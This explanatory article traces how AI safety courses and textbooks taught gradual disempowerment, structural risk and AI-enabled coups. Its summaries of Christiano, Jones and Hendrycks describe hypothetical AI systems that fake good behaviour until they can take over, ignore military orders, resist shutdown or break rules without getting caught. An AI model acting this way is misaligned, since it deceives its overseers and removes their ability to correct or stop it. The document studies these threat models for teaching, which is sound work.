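# How structural risk, gradual disempowerment and power concentration entered introductory AI safety courses, 2024–2025

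## Risks without a misaligned AI, and how introductory courses teach them

Introductory AI safety courses are reading programmes, usually free and a few weeks long, on how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and what people could do about it. Until about 2024 they mainly taught one threat model, which is an account of what causes a catastrophe, how it unfolds and what harm it does. In it, developers build a very capable AI system that turns out to have goals nobody intended and takes control from humans. In 2024 and 2025 course designers added threat models that don't require an AI with unintended goals. People might gradually hand over control of the economy and the state to AI, a small group might seize power using AI that does exactly what they tell it, or competition might push firms and governments to drop human checks on their AI.

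Richard Ngo's 2021 post *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, which set out an early and much-copied course, shows the older emphasis on misaligned AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.) The course's week on threat models opens with the question "How might misaligned AGIs cause catastrophes, and how might we stop them?" A catastrophe without a misaligned AI has no obvious place under that question, although the last taught week, on governance, included a reading on failures of cooperation.

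### Four families of catastrophe

Takeover is a catastrophe in which misaligned AI deliberately takes control from humans. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) groups Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Joseph Carlsmith among the writers whose accounts feature a rapid seizure of control, and contrasts them with a newer class of scenarios in which smaller disruptions accumulate. A takeover can happen without any human intending harm, for example when careful developers fail to solve a hard technical problem.

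Structural risk comes from incentives and interactions among many actors, with no single AI or person at fault. Some courses and textbooks call it systemic risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) classes a harm as structural if correcting one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it.

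Gradual disempowerment means that humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces their labour and decision-making. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, with no single defining event. In its flowchart, widespread use of capable AI leads to the loss of paid work, which leaves people unable to afford basic needs.

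Power concentration means a small group gaining extreme and lasting power through AI that obeys them. Its most severe form is the AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of state power that becomes possible because AI replaces the people whose cooperation a coup once needed.

| Family | Misaligned AI needed? | Human wrongdoer needed? | Sudden or slow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Yes | No | Sudden in the best-known accounts |
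| Structural risk | No | No | Either: a military crisis can take days, a monopoly years |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | Slow |
| Power concentration | No | Yes, in a coup | A coup is sudden, though the build-up may be slow |

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup, and holds that the danger exists whether or not developers manage to align AI. Developers who succeed can align the system to one person. Even without a misaligned AI, a coup has people who intend it, so a course that presents coups as one more unintended harm is mistaken.

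Whether the AI in a coup counts as aligned depends on whose intentions the definition includes. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted in ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report* (2026), describes misaligned systems as having "goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, or society more broadly". By that definition, an AI system that faithfully follows a president's orders to help overthrow a constitution is misaligned, because society did not want the coup. Shah and colleagues consider only the developer's intent, so under their definition the same system is aligned if the developer is the plotter. The label "risk without a misaligned AI" is therefore useful only if alignment is defined narrowly, by the intentions of developers and users.

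Human and AI seizures of power are also harder to separate than the table suggests. Plotters might unknowingly rely on AI that is only pretending to be loyal, and Forethought thinks such a coup could well succeed for a time, until the AI systems took power for themselves. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post announcing the report, asks how to classify a coup after which the AIs are almost certain to end up in power and are keeping the human leader in place for convenience, but nobody in the discussion settles the question.

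Some of these families of risk include others. *Risk Areas*, a web summary of the Google DeepMind paper, lists gradual loss of human control over political and economic decisions as a structural risk, which would make gradual disempowerment one kind of structural risk among several. Power concentration has no agreed category. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of the online textbook AI Safety Atlas, puts it under systemic risks, described as threats "no single actor intended". That description fits a market in which a few companies end up with most of the capability, but it fits a planned coup poorly. The International AI Safety Report classifies possible loss of control as a malfunction and risks to human autonomy as systemic, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Because these classifications differ, anyone comparing courses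 has to check which harm each reading describes rather than rely on the headings.

### Where "structural risk" comes from

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed the structural perspective to complement the two categories most AI policy analysts used at the time. These were misuse, where people use AI unethically or maliciously, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. They objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, so policy concentrates on that step too, with ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits.

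The article's main illustration is the European railway system of 1914. On one prominent reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which helped cause and widen the war. The trains ran as their designers intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as the article acknowledges. It also compares such situations to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

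AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. If better data processing let one state track another's missiles and submarines, even a defensively minded government might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI. Existing incentives can also make AI more dangerous. Investigators found that an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. Commentators had initially blamed the car's vision system. The engineers worried that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

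In competitive erosion of oversight, firms or states face similar pressure to cut human checks on AI because rivals who cut them gain an advantage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe found a military example in remarks by Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary. He thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an edge from "operating at machine speed".

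*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written in collaboration with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure primarily as a way of looking at risks, including accidents and misuse, rather than as a type of risk. The Uber crash, for example, was partly an accident and partly a product of incentives. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much structural causes matter to a particular risk.

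By 2025 the structural perspective had become closer to a category of risk. Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, list four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment and mistakes divide the old accident category according to whether the AI knows that it is acting against the developer's intent. They warn that the four areas overlap and do not cover everything, and they leave structural risks out of the paper's scope because these often call for new norms or institutions that an AI developer can hardly provide. The shift matters for teaching because a course can give a category its own session and readings. An outsider can find that session in a reading list and measure it much more easily than a perspective that runs through every week of the course.

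### How the courses work

EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, ran the 2021 course online. The cohort before Ngo's post had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators. Participants read for eight weeks and then did a project. Each week, groups of four to six met a facilitator for an hour and a half to discuss the readings and exercises. According to the announcement *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the early 2023 round kept the eight weeks and required around four hours a week, and the same team by then worked as BlueDot Impact.

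BlueDot Impact, a London-based nonprofit founded in 2022, recommends starting with its AGI Strategy course. According to the web page *AGI Strategy*, the course takes 25 hours over five weeks or five days. Each week or day has three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour video meeting with around eight peers.

University groups run their own versions. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI safety student group, MAIA, describes an eight-week reading group taught in small sections with teaching assistants and no work outside the meetings. A Centre for Effective Altruism guide for local organisers (2023) pointed them to Ngo's curriculum, including a version that fits all the reading into a two-hour session. BlueDot Impact's *Running versions of our courses* (2026) lets student societies copy and adapt BlueDot's reading lists, exercises and discussion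 documents without asking, as long as they credit BlueDot and use a different name. The number of courses covering a topic is therefore a poor guide to opinion in the field, since a dozen student groups that start teaching power concentration in the same term may all be following one designer in London.

Textbook authors and laboratories also produce teaching material. People can read the AI Safety Atlas or take a laboratory's short course without joining a group.

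Nearly all these programmes rank their texts, which helps busy people decide what to skip. Every participant is expected to finish the core readings before the session, or during it if the group reads together. Courses may label the other texts optional, recommended or further reading. Ngo's 2021 list gave a time in minutes for each core reading, and also included optional readings and two exercises, from which participants picked one. The *AI Futurism Reading List* from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, stars the texts to prioritise for anyone with only about an hour.

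### Measuring a topic's share

Researchers have studied other new subjects through their course documents. *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (2026) coded the learning objectives, assessments, topics and tools in 23 publicly available syllabi and sets of course materials. Such documents record what the course designer planned, which may differ from what participants do. There are three workable measures of how much room an AI safety course gives a topic.

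Study time, the minutes a course assigns to each reading or exercise, is the most exact measure. It can be used to compare, for example, an hour on takeover with ten minutes on coups. But the minutes are a designer's estimate, and nobody has timed the readers. They also give longer readings more weight. In 2021, one long paper on dangerous technologies counted for four times as much as a short post in the same week. A course may also let participants choose what to read. The spring 2026 version of BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy includes a page called *Racing to a Better Future*, and the menu beside it lists power concentration and gradual disempowerment as separate options alongside pandemics and infrastructure collapse, each with its own minutes. Adding up the minutes for every option would count hours of reading that many participants never did.

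Many courses publish no minutes, so what they taught has to be inferred from each text's rank in the reading list. Rank shows which texts the designer thought everyone should read, but little about what those texts cover. The overview in MAIA's *Threat Models* names both gradual disempowerment and power concentration, while the specialised papers on them rank below the core list. A participant who reads only the core texts may still encounter both topics, because one of those texts is a general survey of catastrophic risks. The same label can also mean different ranks in different courses, as "Recommended" is MAIA's second tier and Redwood's first.

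Discussion took up two of every five course hours at BlueDot and all of them at MAIA. Discussion time comes closest to showing what participants did together, but it is also the hardest to reconstruct. A session plan may assign twenty minutes to a question that the group drops after five or discusses for most of the evening. Few groups publish records of their meetings, so the plan is usually the only evidence.

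Dates need similar care, because designers revise these pages without keeping the old text. The Internet Archive, whose Wayback Machine stores copies of web pages, explains that the date in a stored page's address is the day its software visited. A copy from March that includes a session on coups shows that the session was live in March, but it may have been there since the previous autumn. If an earlier copy lacks the session, the session was added between the two visits.

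Even a page with a clear publication date can contain later changes. A reader of Ngo's 2021 post complained in the comments that the core readings on misalignment assumed AGI would have large-scale goals. Ngo agreed and replied that he had swapped in a report by Carlsmith, which the post now lists. Archived copies can also mix dates, because an archive may save the parts of a page at different times. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014) describes an archived weather page from December 2004 that included an image from January 2013. If a course site loads its menu separately from its lessons, an archived copy could similarly show a new list of topics beside old readings.

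## Gradual loss of control in the alignment course, 2021 to 2024

The idea that people could gradually lose control to AI was in the Cambridge course from its first year, well before the term "gradual disempowerment" caught on. Participants mostly encountered it in *What failure looks like* (2019), a blog post by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback. Ngo included the post in the core readings in both 2021 and 2022.

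An early version of the course may have assigned more reading on gradual loss of control and structural risk. The *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, another group's adaptation of the Cambridge syllabus, has two weeks on threat models. Christiano's post is required reading in one, and Andrew Critch's *What multipolar failure looks like* is required in the other. Critch's 2021 post is best known for the production web, a story in which automated companies together slip out of human control. The last week includes Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article on accidents, misuse and structure, along with 14 pages on politics from a research agenda by Dafoe. The group credits Cambridge for all of this but doesn't mark its own changes, so it may have chosen some of these readings itself. Neither Critch's post nor Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article was among the core readings in the list Ngo published in October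 2021.

### Christiano's slow failure and his sudden one

*What failure looks like* describes what Christiano thinks would probably happen if developers fail at intent alignment, which means building AI that tries to do what its operators want. He considers this scenario more likely than one in which a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. Part I describes a slow decline with no obvious turning point. In Part II, AI systems that have come to seek influence cause a sudden collapse.

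Part I starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many forms of persuasion and keep the ones that work. This method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice would make society better, because there is no quick way to check whether the help succeeded. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal, since it lets them test enormous numbers of strategies against any target they can measure. Companies and governments already favor measurable targets, and AI would strengthen that tendency.

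People give AI systems measurable stand-ins for goals that are hard to measure, such as profit for value to customers, or a fall in complaints for good policing. Eventually the best way to raise profit is to manipulate consumers and capture regulators, and the best way to reduce complaints is to suppress them and hide police failures. For a while people notice, adjust the measures and restrict the worst abuses. But the arrangement becomes too complex for humans to work out the corrections themselves, so they hand that job to automated trial and error, which again optimizes for something measurable. Large attempts at reform then meet resistance from millions of systems, each optimizing for its own simple goal.

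In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", there may be no moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. Many sense it, but their efforts at reform are poorly aimed. Intellectuals disagree about whether the situation is bad, partly because people do get richer for a while. A state that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily, so competition rules out one obvious remedy. At the end, investors still own shares and officials still hold office, but nobody can control the course of events.

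Part II is about what training selects for. A developer who trains an AI system is in effect searching through a huge number of possible ways of behaving and keeping whatever scores well. A system that wants influence will score well too, because doing the job well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he worries because influence is useful for a great many goals, and few of them match what the developer intended. He is somewhat reassured that training changes systems a little at a time, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to seek influence effectively. Once influence-seekers exist, though, they are hard to weed out, because if developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, the best strategy for an influence-seeker is to seem nice.

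In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems are useful and look harmless for some time. Some may fail in isolation, such as an automated company that runs off with its money, but if people handle the small failures well, they may never get a clear warning of the larger danger. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures, and influence-seeking systems would no longer gain anything by behaving well. Christiano says control could also be lost quietly, with military leaders giving an order one day and finding that their automated forces ignore it.

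Part II clearly describes a takeover, but Part I is harder to classify. It doesn't require any AI to seek power over people, and much of the damage comes from competition and from institutions that already reward the wrong things, so it now reads like an early account of gradual disempowerment. But the systems are still misaligned, because they pursue proxies rather than what their owners really wanted, and Christiano presents the whole post as a description of what follows if alignment fails. He also doesn't fully separate the two parts, since he sees no clear line between a system whose proxy has broken down and one that isn't pursuing the proxy at all. If influence-seekers take hold, he expects them to turn the slow decline of Part I into a rapid and total loss of control.

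The speed of the decline is also uncertain. A commenter complained that readers would think no robot armies seize control in these scenarios, and pointed to a Vox article whose writer seemed to have understood the post that way. Christiano agreed that a takeover by force would follow fairly soon in calendar time. He had concentrated on the earlier period because he thought people could still do something then, but he conceded that Part I was misleading on this point and that the period might seem quite brief to an onlooker. The post that introduced many participants to gradual loss of control therefore treats it largely as a stage on the way to takeover rather than as a competing forecast.

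### The post's place in the 2022 and 2023 courses

In the late 2022 version of Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, Christiano's post takes up 20 of the 100 minutes of core reading in Week 3, on threat models. Ngo introduced Part I of the post as a case of outer misalignment, where developers train a system towards the wrong goal. He introduced Part II as inner misalignment, where the system picks up a different goal from the one it was trained towards. Participants therefore met both parts as further ways for misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe that could happen before any sudden burst of self-improvement.

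In one exercise that week, Ngo asked them to compare influence-seeking AI with profit-seeking companies, and to consider what stops companies from behaving catastrophically and whether the same checks would work on AI. The exercise raises a good question about institutions, but it concerns Part II, and he set no exercise that week on easy-to-measure goals.

Ngo recommended Critch's post (45 minutes) and a second failure story by Christiano (20 minutes) only as further reading, describing both as scenarios in which coordination fails badly. Two core readings in week 7 were also relevant: Dafoe's overview of AI governance and Jesse Clifton's piece on how cooperation could fail once advanced AI exists (25 minutes each). The week also covered careers advice and agent foundations, a mathematical research programme on how to describe AI systems that are part of the world they act in. One of the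 six discussion prompts asked how worried participants were about "misuse vs structural vs accident risk". Ngo noted beside it that the accident category included the misalignment risks they had been discussing for most of the course.

His timings support this. The core readings for the seven taught weeks total about 645 minutes, excluding one paper that participants chose themselves in Week 4. The readings by Christiano, Dafoe and Clifton account for 70 of those minutes, or 11%. That count is generous because about half of Christiano's post is on influence-seekers and Dafoe's text is a general introduction to governance. Part I of Christiano's post alone would take perhaps ten minutes, less than 2% of the core reading.

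By early 2023 the course no longer gave threat models their own week. Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, a facilitator's notes on that round, lists Christiano's post under Week 3, which was now on goal misgeneralisation. This is when a system's skills carry over to new situations but the goal it has learned is the wrong one, so the theme suits Part II of the post much better than Part I. Reynolds marks several texts as optional but not this one, so it was probably still core. He also thought the post was the most accessible introduction to the alignment problem for anyone short of time.

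In the last taught week, groups now chose between 80 minutes of reading on governance and 100 minutes on agent foundations. Clifton's text had moved to the agent foundations list. Reynolds preferred governance, but his group chose agent foundations. BlueDot Impact told participants that it couldn't cover governance in much depth in one week and pointed them to its separate governance course.

### Jones separates three ways of losing control

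After its March 2023 round, the alignment course did not start another until March 2024 (BlueDot Impact, 2024). Participants in 2024 got a new introduction to the risks, BlueDot Impact's *What risks does AI pose?*, which Adam Jones, who worked on the curriculum, had written that February. Its 14 sections start with software that makes mistakes and end with risks nobody has foreseen. Gradual loss of control, sudden loss of control and active takeover each have a section.

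Jones takes his account of gradual loss of control from Christiano. He keeps the mechanism of Part I and says more about why people would go along with it:

- Businesses and governments have strong economic reasons to let AI do some tasks, then whole jobs, and eventually to let it run companies and public institutions.
- They give it goals they can measure, such as raising the share price. A company run that way could end up defrauding customers, falsifying its accounts and hiding this from regulators.
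- The AI's strategies may be too complicated for people to follow, and some organisations will cut human oversight simply because it costs money.
- Even where the problems are obvious, people may deploy the systems anyway, particularly if they think they are in a race. Jones's example is Microsoft, which launched its Bing chatbot early although OpenAI had warned about inaccurate or unhinged answers.

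At scale, this could lead to a world where a lot is going wrong and the systems are too complex or too powerful to fix. In this account, the erosion of oversight through competition is one step in a longer sequence, though other authors treat it as a risk in its own right.

Jones uses the case of the British Post Office to answer the common objection that people wouldn't put systems they don't understand, or know to be faulty, in positions of power, or that human oversight would catch the problems. In the late 1990s the Post Office introduced an IT system whose bugs caused accounting errors, and it then prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters, the people who ran its local branches. It insisted that the system was reliable as contrary evidence mounted, and it was still fighting court cases in 2019 even though it knew its defence was false. By Jones's figures, the courts, which were supposed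 to be the human check, sent 236 subpostmasters to prison, and the prosecutions caused at least four suicides.

This case is a good answer to anyone who thinks institutions wouldn't trust a faulty system with people's lives. It is weaker evidence for Jones's larger account, because the accounting software wasn't pursuing any goal and didn't gain influence by outperforming human judgement. The harm came from managers who kept defending it. The case supports one step in Jones's sequence, where an organisation stops responding to evidence about a machine, but further argument is needed to show that a whole society could become unable to correct itself.

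Sudden loss of control could follow if an AI system became good enough to improve itself, with each improvement making the next one easier. Humans might have no time to react. A system with the wrong goal could then produce the gradual outcome much faster, or attempt a takeover. Jones adds that even if people kept control of such a system, whoever was in charge of it would have a huge amount of power to abuse. That is power concentration, though he doesn't develop the point there.

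AI systems might attempt an active takeover because surviving, gaining resources and holding power would help them achieve whatever other goals they have. They might behave well until they could win. Jones says the gradual and sudden routes don't require any intention to disempower humans.

But an AI can lack that intention and still be misaligned. Jones calls the share-price goal a form of outer misalignment, as Ngo had called Part I. Participants in 2024 learned that humans could lose control without any AI plotting against them. Jones doesn't make the further claim in this article that humans could lose control to AI that does exactly what each of its owners wants.

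He deals with power concentration earlier, between bioterrorism and war, under the heading "Authoritarianism, Inequality, and Bad Value Lock-in". Following Dafoe, he describes a market in which the company with the most capable AI can offer the best deal on a wide range of services. That would concentrate wealth, which makes a coup more tempting. AI that does nearly every task as well as a person might also leave few jobs. He then draws on *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Woodside and Mazeika, Center for AI Safety), which BlueDot also recorded as audio for its participants. The overview argues that a totalitarian government could use AI to censor, watch and fight, and would no longer need millions of citizens willing to work for it. Such a regime could also outlast its founder and preserve whatever moral mistakes its rulers had built into their systems.

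In early 2024, a BlueDot text already described the central mechanism of an AI-enabled coup, replacing people with machines. It did not explain how plotters would seize power or who they would be.

### What participants read and discussed in 2024

BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment?*, an archived reading list for Unit 2 of the course, has seven core texts, including Jones's article, with a total time of 2 hours 10 minutes. Going by their titles, most of the others are general introductions or arguments about why alignment may be hard. Christiano's post is the first of 20 optional resources, and Critch's isn't on the reading list.

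The list probably dates from the June 2024 round or later. In March, BlueDot called the second session "What is AI safety?", and before June it moved some material from the first week into the second. Participants in March may well have read Jones's article a week earlier, since the plan for Session 1 included a question about which of the risks in the readings they found realistic.

BlueDot's list gives no reading times for individual texts, but Jones's section on gradual loss of control is a little under 400 words, about an eighth of the article, and most people would read it in about two minutes. It is slightly longer than the section on active takeover. Still, participants who did only the core reading in 2024 got a summary of Part I, while those in 2022 had read the original.

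Few of them are likely to have read Christiano's post as a further resource. Jones reports in his *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that these optional texts rarely had more than 20 readers each. His count excludes Christiano's post because he left out any text that had previously been core. He also suspected that some people read optional texts without ticking them off.

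| Round | *What failure looks like* | Other core texts touching on structural risk |
|---|---|---|
| Early Cambridge syllabus, in another group's adaptation | Required, Week 3 | Critch; Zwetsloot and Dafoe; Dafoe on AI politics |
| Late 2022 | Core, Week 3 (20 minutes) | Dafoe (25 minutes); Clifton (25 minutes) |
| Early 2023 | Probably core, Week 3 | Dafoe or Clifton, depending on the group's choice in Week 7 |
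| 2024 | Optional, Unit 2 | Jones |

The meetings gave participants more time on these questions than the readings did. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* for March 2024 sets aside 30 minutes of the 110-minute first session for "Automation, software, and complex failures". Participants had prepared by writing about how AI would affect their own job and by researching a case of complex software failure. They were to consider which features of that case might reappear in a world where AI systems had "taken most of the jobs" or where governments relied on them for most decisions. The exercise, in effect the Post Office argument in another form, was planned as five minutes of thinking alone, nine of talking in pairs and twelve of group discussion.

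A 45-minute role-play followed. A secretive company called Agentia AI is about to release a system that can do many remote jobs at a fraction of the cost of human labour. The system usually does what people want, but users can get around its safeguards. Nobody else outside the company knows about the release, and the group has 24 hours' notice to agree on a plan. Halfway through, the facilitator reveals that the release went ahead and that North Korea has stolen the model. North Korea is threatening serious harm unless the United States helps it expand its nuclear weapons programme.

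The story opens with a reckless release and its effects on work and society, and the second half covers misuse by a state. At no point does an AI turn against people. z0u, a participant who blogged about the course in late 2024, described considering mass job losses that lead to civil unrest, and a hostile state that sets off an arms race by having the technology. z0u was struck by how inevitable escalation seemed and reported raising their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 50%. Most participants found the role-play engaging, according to Jones, but some doubted that the scenario was realistic, and BlueDot made changes to it.

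In a 35-minute activity in Session 2, participants voted on six statements and then discussed where they disagreed. One statement was "We won't hand over control to systems we don't understand", the objection Jones had used the Post Office to answer. Others covered whether AIs will compete with humans for resources and whether good AIs will protect people from bad ones. Jones wrote afterwards that participants probably agreed too often in the voting activities and that BlueDot had tried out different statements during the week. Participants spent another 40 minutes of the session explaining real cases of misalignment to each other and classifying them as outer or inner.

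How much of the discussion was structural depends mainly on how one counts the role-play. The exercise on automation and complex failures was clearly structural, and together with six minutes from the vote it took 36 minutes. That is just under 5% of the total if all seven taught sessions were as long as those two. Including the whole role-play raises the share to a little over 10%, though much of the role-play dealt with a stolen model and a nuclear threat. These are planned times, which BlueDot told facilitators to treat as guidelines.

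After Session 2, the plans cover training with human feedback, supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to judge, looking inside models, and technical approaches to governance. Gradual loss of control came up in the first two weeks as a reason to care about alignment. Participants spent most of the course on techniques for making individual systems behave as intended. Those techniques would help with badly chosen goals but would do much less to stop firms from cutting oversight to keep up with each other.

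### Concentrated power in the governance course

Students who wanted more on politics and institutions could take the separate governance course. According to its launch announcement, *AI Governance Course*, it consisted of eight weeks of readings and discussions followed by a four-week project. The Centre for Effective Altruism listed the course second in its guide for local groups, after Ngo's alignment curriculum, and described it as a foundation for research or policy work. A group with time for only one course would probably have picked alignment.

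An early version of the governance course did assign material on concentrated power. The Week 4 reading included two sections of Dafoe's research agenda *AI Governance*, on international security and ideal governance. Dafoe's long list of risks includes inequality, a world market dominated by a few firms, and "reinforced totalitarianism", along with job losses and strategic instability. The agenda is more a guide to open research questions than an explanation of how any of these risks would come about.

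By the third quarter of 2023, the course had one week on catastrophic risks and another on the challenges of making AI safe, each with 80 minutes of reading. Reynolds's *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* lists no week on concentrated power. The topic came up in the first reading of Week 2, BlueDot Impact's overview of how AI might worsen long-running dangers. The overview named "misuse of concentrated power" as one of six dangers, along with bioterrorism, disinformation, war, other failures of coordination, and unknown risks. Five readings shared the week's 80 minutes, so the core reading on concentrated power can hardly have taken more than a few minutes.

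Jones seems to have based his 2024 article partly on that overview, since he draws on the same authors and introduces the passage on bioterrorism in almost the same words. If he did, the alignment course got its section on authoritarianism from the governance course, which treated concentrated power as an old political problem that AI might worsen. BlueDot covered what it called the more novel risks from AI in readings separate from that overview.

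The remedies in the 2023 governance course also suited other dangers better. Participants had 100 minutes of reading on non-proliferation, which means preventing more people from getting advanced AI or the chips it depends on, and another 100 on international agreements. Those measures make sense if the main worry is that too many people could build something dangerous. Someone worried about coups would ask who still controls the technology once everyone else is shut out, and no week of the course focused on that question.

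## Two textbooks of 2024 and 2025 on competition, institutions and power

In 2024 and 2025, two introductory textbooks covered structural risk. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), and a team at the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) wrote the *AI Safety Atlas*. Both include the claim, which Jones left out of his 2024 article, that people could lose control even to AI that does what its owners want. Hendrycks writes that humanity could gradually and permanently lose its power "even if AI systems are fully under human control" and the leading companies and states mean well.

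On the funding site Manifund, the Atlas team complained that AI safety courses were a patchwork of links to blog posts and papers that varied in technical depth and style. They wanted to replace these with one continuous text, and reported that various courses and universities already used an early version. A course that adopts a textbook also adopts its way of dividing up the subject, so it matters where each book covers competition and power.

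### Four sources of catastrophe

The Center for AI Safety taught Hendrycks's book as an online course in 2024. The course ends with four weeks of projects, according to *Print edition*, a page on the book's website. The opening chapter adapts the 2023 overview by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside that BlueDot had recorded for its own participants. It sorts catastrophes by what causes them:

- **Malicious use:** people deliberately use AI to do harm. Hendrycks includes power concentration here, alongside bioterrorism and propaganda.
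- **AI race:** competition pushes companies and states to deploy AI unsafely, although none of them wants the result.
- **Organisational risks:** accidents happen because AI systems and the organisations that build them are complex, or because staff don't take safety seriously.
- **Rogue AIs:** AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests. This is the book's version of misaligned AI, and it includes takeover.

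Hendrycks calls the second cause "environmental/structural". To distinguish it from organisational failure, he cites disasters that happened when competition was weak. For example, the space race had largely faded by January 1986, but NASA launched the Challenger shuttle despite evidence of potentially fatal flaws.

The book doesn't assign reading times, so pages are the best measure of each topic's share.

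| Source | Pages in the opening chapter | Share of the four | Fictional story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 8, of which about 2 on power concentration | 19% | Extremists design a virus |
| AI race | 14 | 33% | Automated armies start a war; an economy runs without people |
| Organisational risks | 9 | 21% | Executives overrule their risk officer |
| Rogue AIs | 11 | 26% | An AI behaves well until it is too costly to shut down |

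The AI race gets more pages than rogue AIs. Counting sections would not show this, because the web edition, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, gives each of the four sources of risk exactly one of the 54 sections in its eight chapters. In Ngo's 2022 alignment course, by contrast, structural topics made up at most 11% of the core reading.

Power concentration gets about 5% of these pages and has no story of its own. Hendrycks introduces it as a possible result of overreacting to other dangers. Governments that fear AI-assisted terrorism might watch their citizens closely and restrict AI to a trusted minority, which could then become a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. He also worries that companies with powerful AI could drown out citizens in politics. He calls this "top-down" misuse, so he recognises that someone may intend it, but he doesn't describe how anyone would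 carry out a coup. His recommendations against malicious use at the end of the chapter include targeted surveillance and limits on access to the most dangerous AI, although he warns that these kinds of measures could go too far.

### How competition wears oversight away

Hendrycks describes competitive erosion of oversight first among armies, then among companies, and finally as a kind of natural selection among AI systems.

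In the military case, the pressure comes from speed. AI can sort through battlefield information faster than officers can, so armies that use it act faster. Once both sides use it, people who insist on reviewing each decision slow their own side down. Commanders hand over more decisions, the fighting speeds up again, and human review becomes even harder. In Hendrycks's story, a new weapon shortens the time available to respond to an attack. Leaders who have spent years promising to keep a "human in the loop" would prefer every country to automate less, but they let AI control retaliation because they don't trust their rivals to hold back. Then one system wrongly detects an attack and strikes, the other side's systems respond, and the war ends before anyone works out how it started.

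Hendrycks compares this to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to each other and a trillion dollars of stock value vanished within minutes. The market soon recovered, but a country might not. He also describes Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Petrov's case is good evidence that a human check can be valuable, but much weaker evidence about whether states would remove one. On that question, Hendrycks argues from incentives that leaders who see defeat as the end of their country might accept a 10% chance of human extinction to avoid a 99% chance of losing a war.

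Companies face a milder version of the same pressure. Ford, competing with foreign carmakers, planned to design and build the Pinto in 25 months, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions. Boeing rushed out an updated aircraft to compete with Airbus, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. Hendrycks expects AI developers with rigorous safety procedures to be slower than their rivals and to lose business to them.

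He then extends the argument from unsafe products to the companies themselves. A company that keeps human staff when AI is cheaper and better would be like a clothing firm that keeps its manual looms. As AI makes business faster and more complicated, the only practical way to cope may be to use more AI. People would then have little reason to learn how anything works, and even if they were well provided for, they would depend completely on AI. Hendrycks calls this enfeeblement. Ford and Boeing support the argument about unsafe products better than the one about companies, since their managers cut corners but kept control. A jury also held Ford liable, but only after people had died.

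The evolutionary argument starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Individuals must differ and pass on their characteristics, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AI meets all three, because developers build many different systems, base new ones on the most successful and copy their rivals. The systems that spread may be those that automate the most work or are hardest to switch off. He calls a trait selfish if it expands AI's influence at people's expense, whether or not the system intends this. A system with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break the law, so it may win more business where cheating is profitable and hard to detect.

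An obvious objection is that developers, unlike natural selection, can choose systems that don't deceive people, and customers and regulators can insist on it. Hendrycks replies that if unselfish AI costs more or performs worse, some competitor will choose the selfish kind. He points to OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and later took on a capped-profit structure to raise money, and to Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to focus more on safety but came to see commercial products as necessary. These examples show that competition can change what a company does, but not that it selects for deceptive AI. Whether it does depends on how often deception gives an advantage and how often people catch it.

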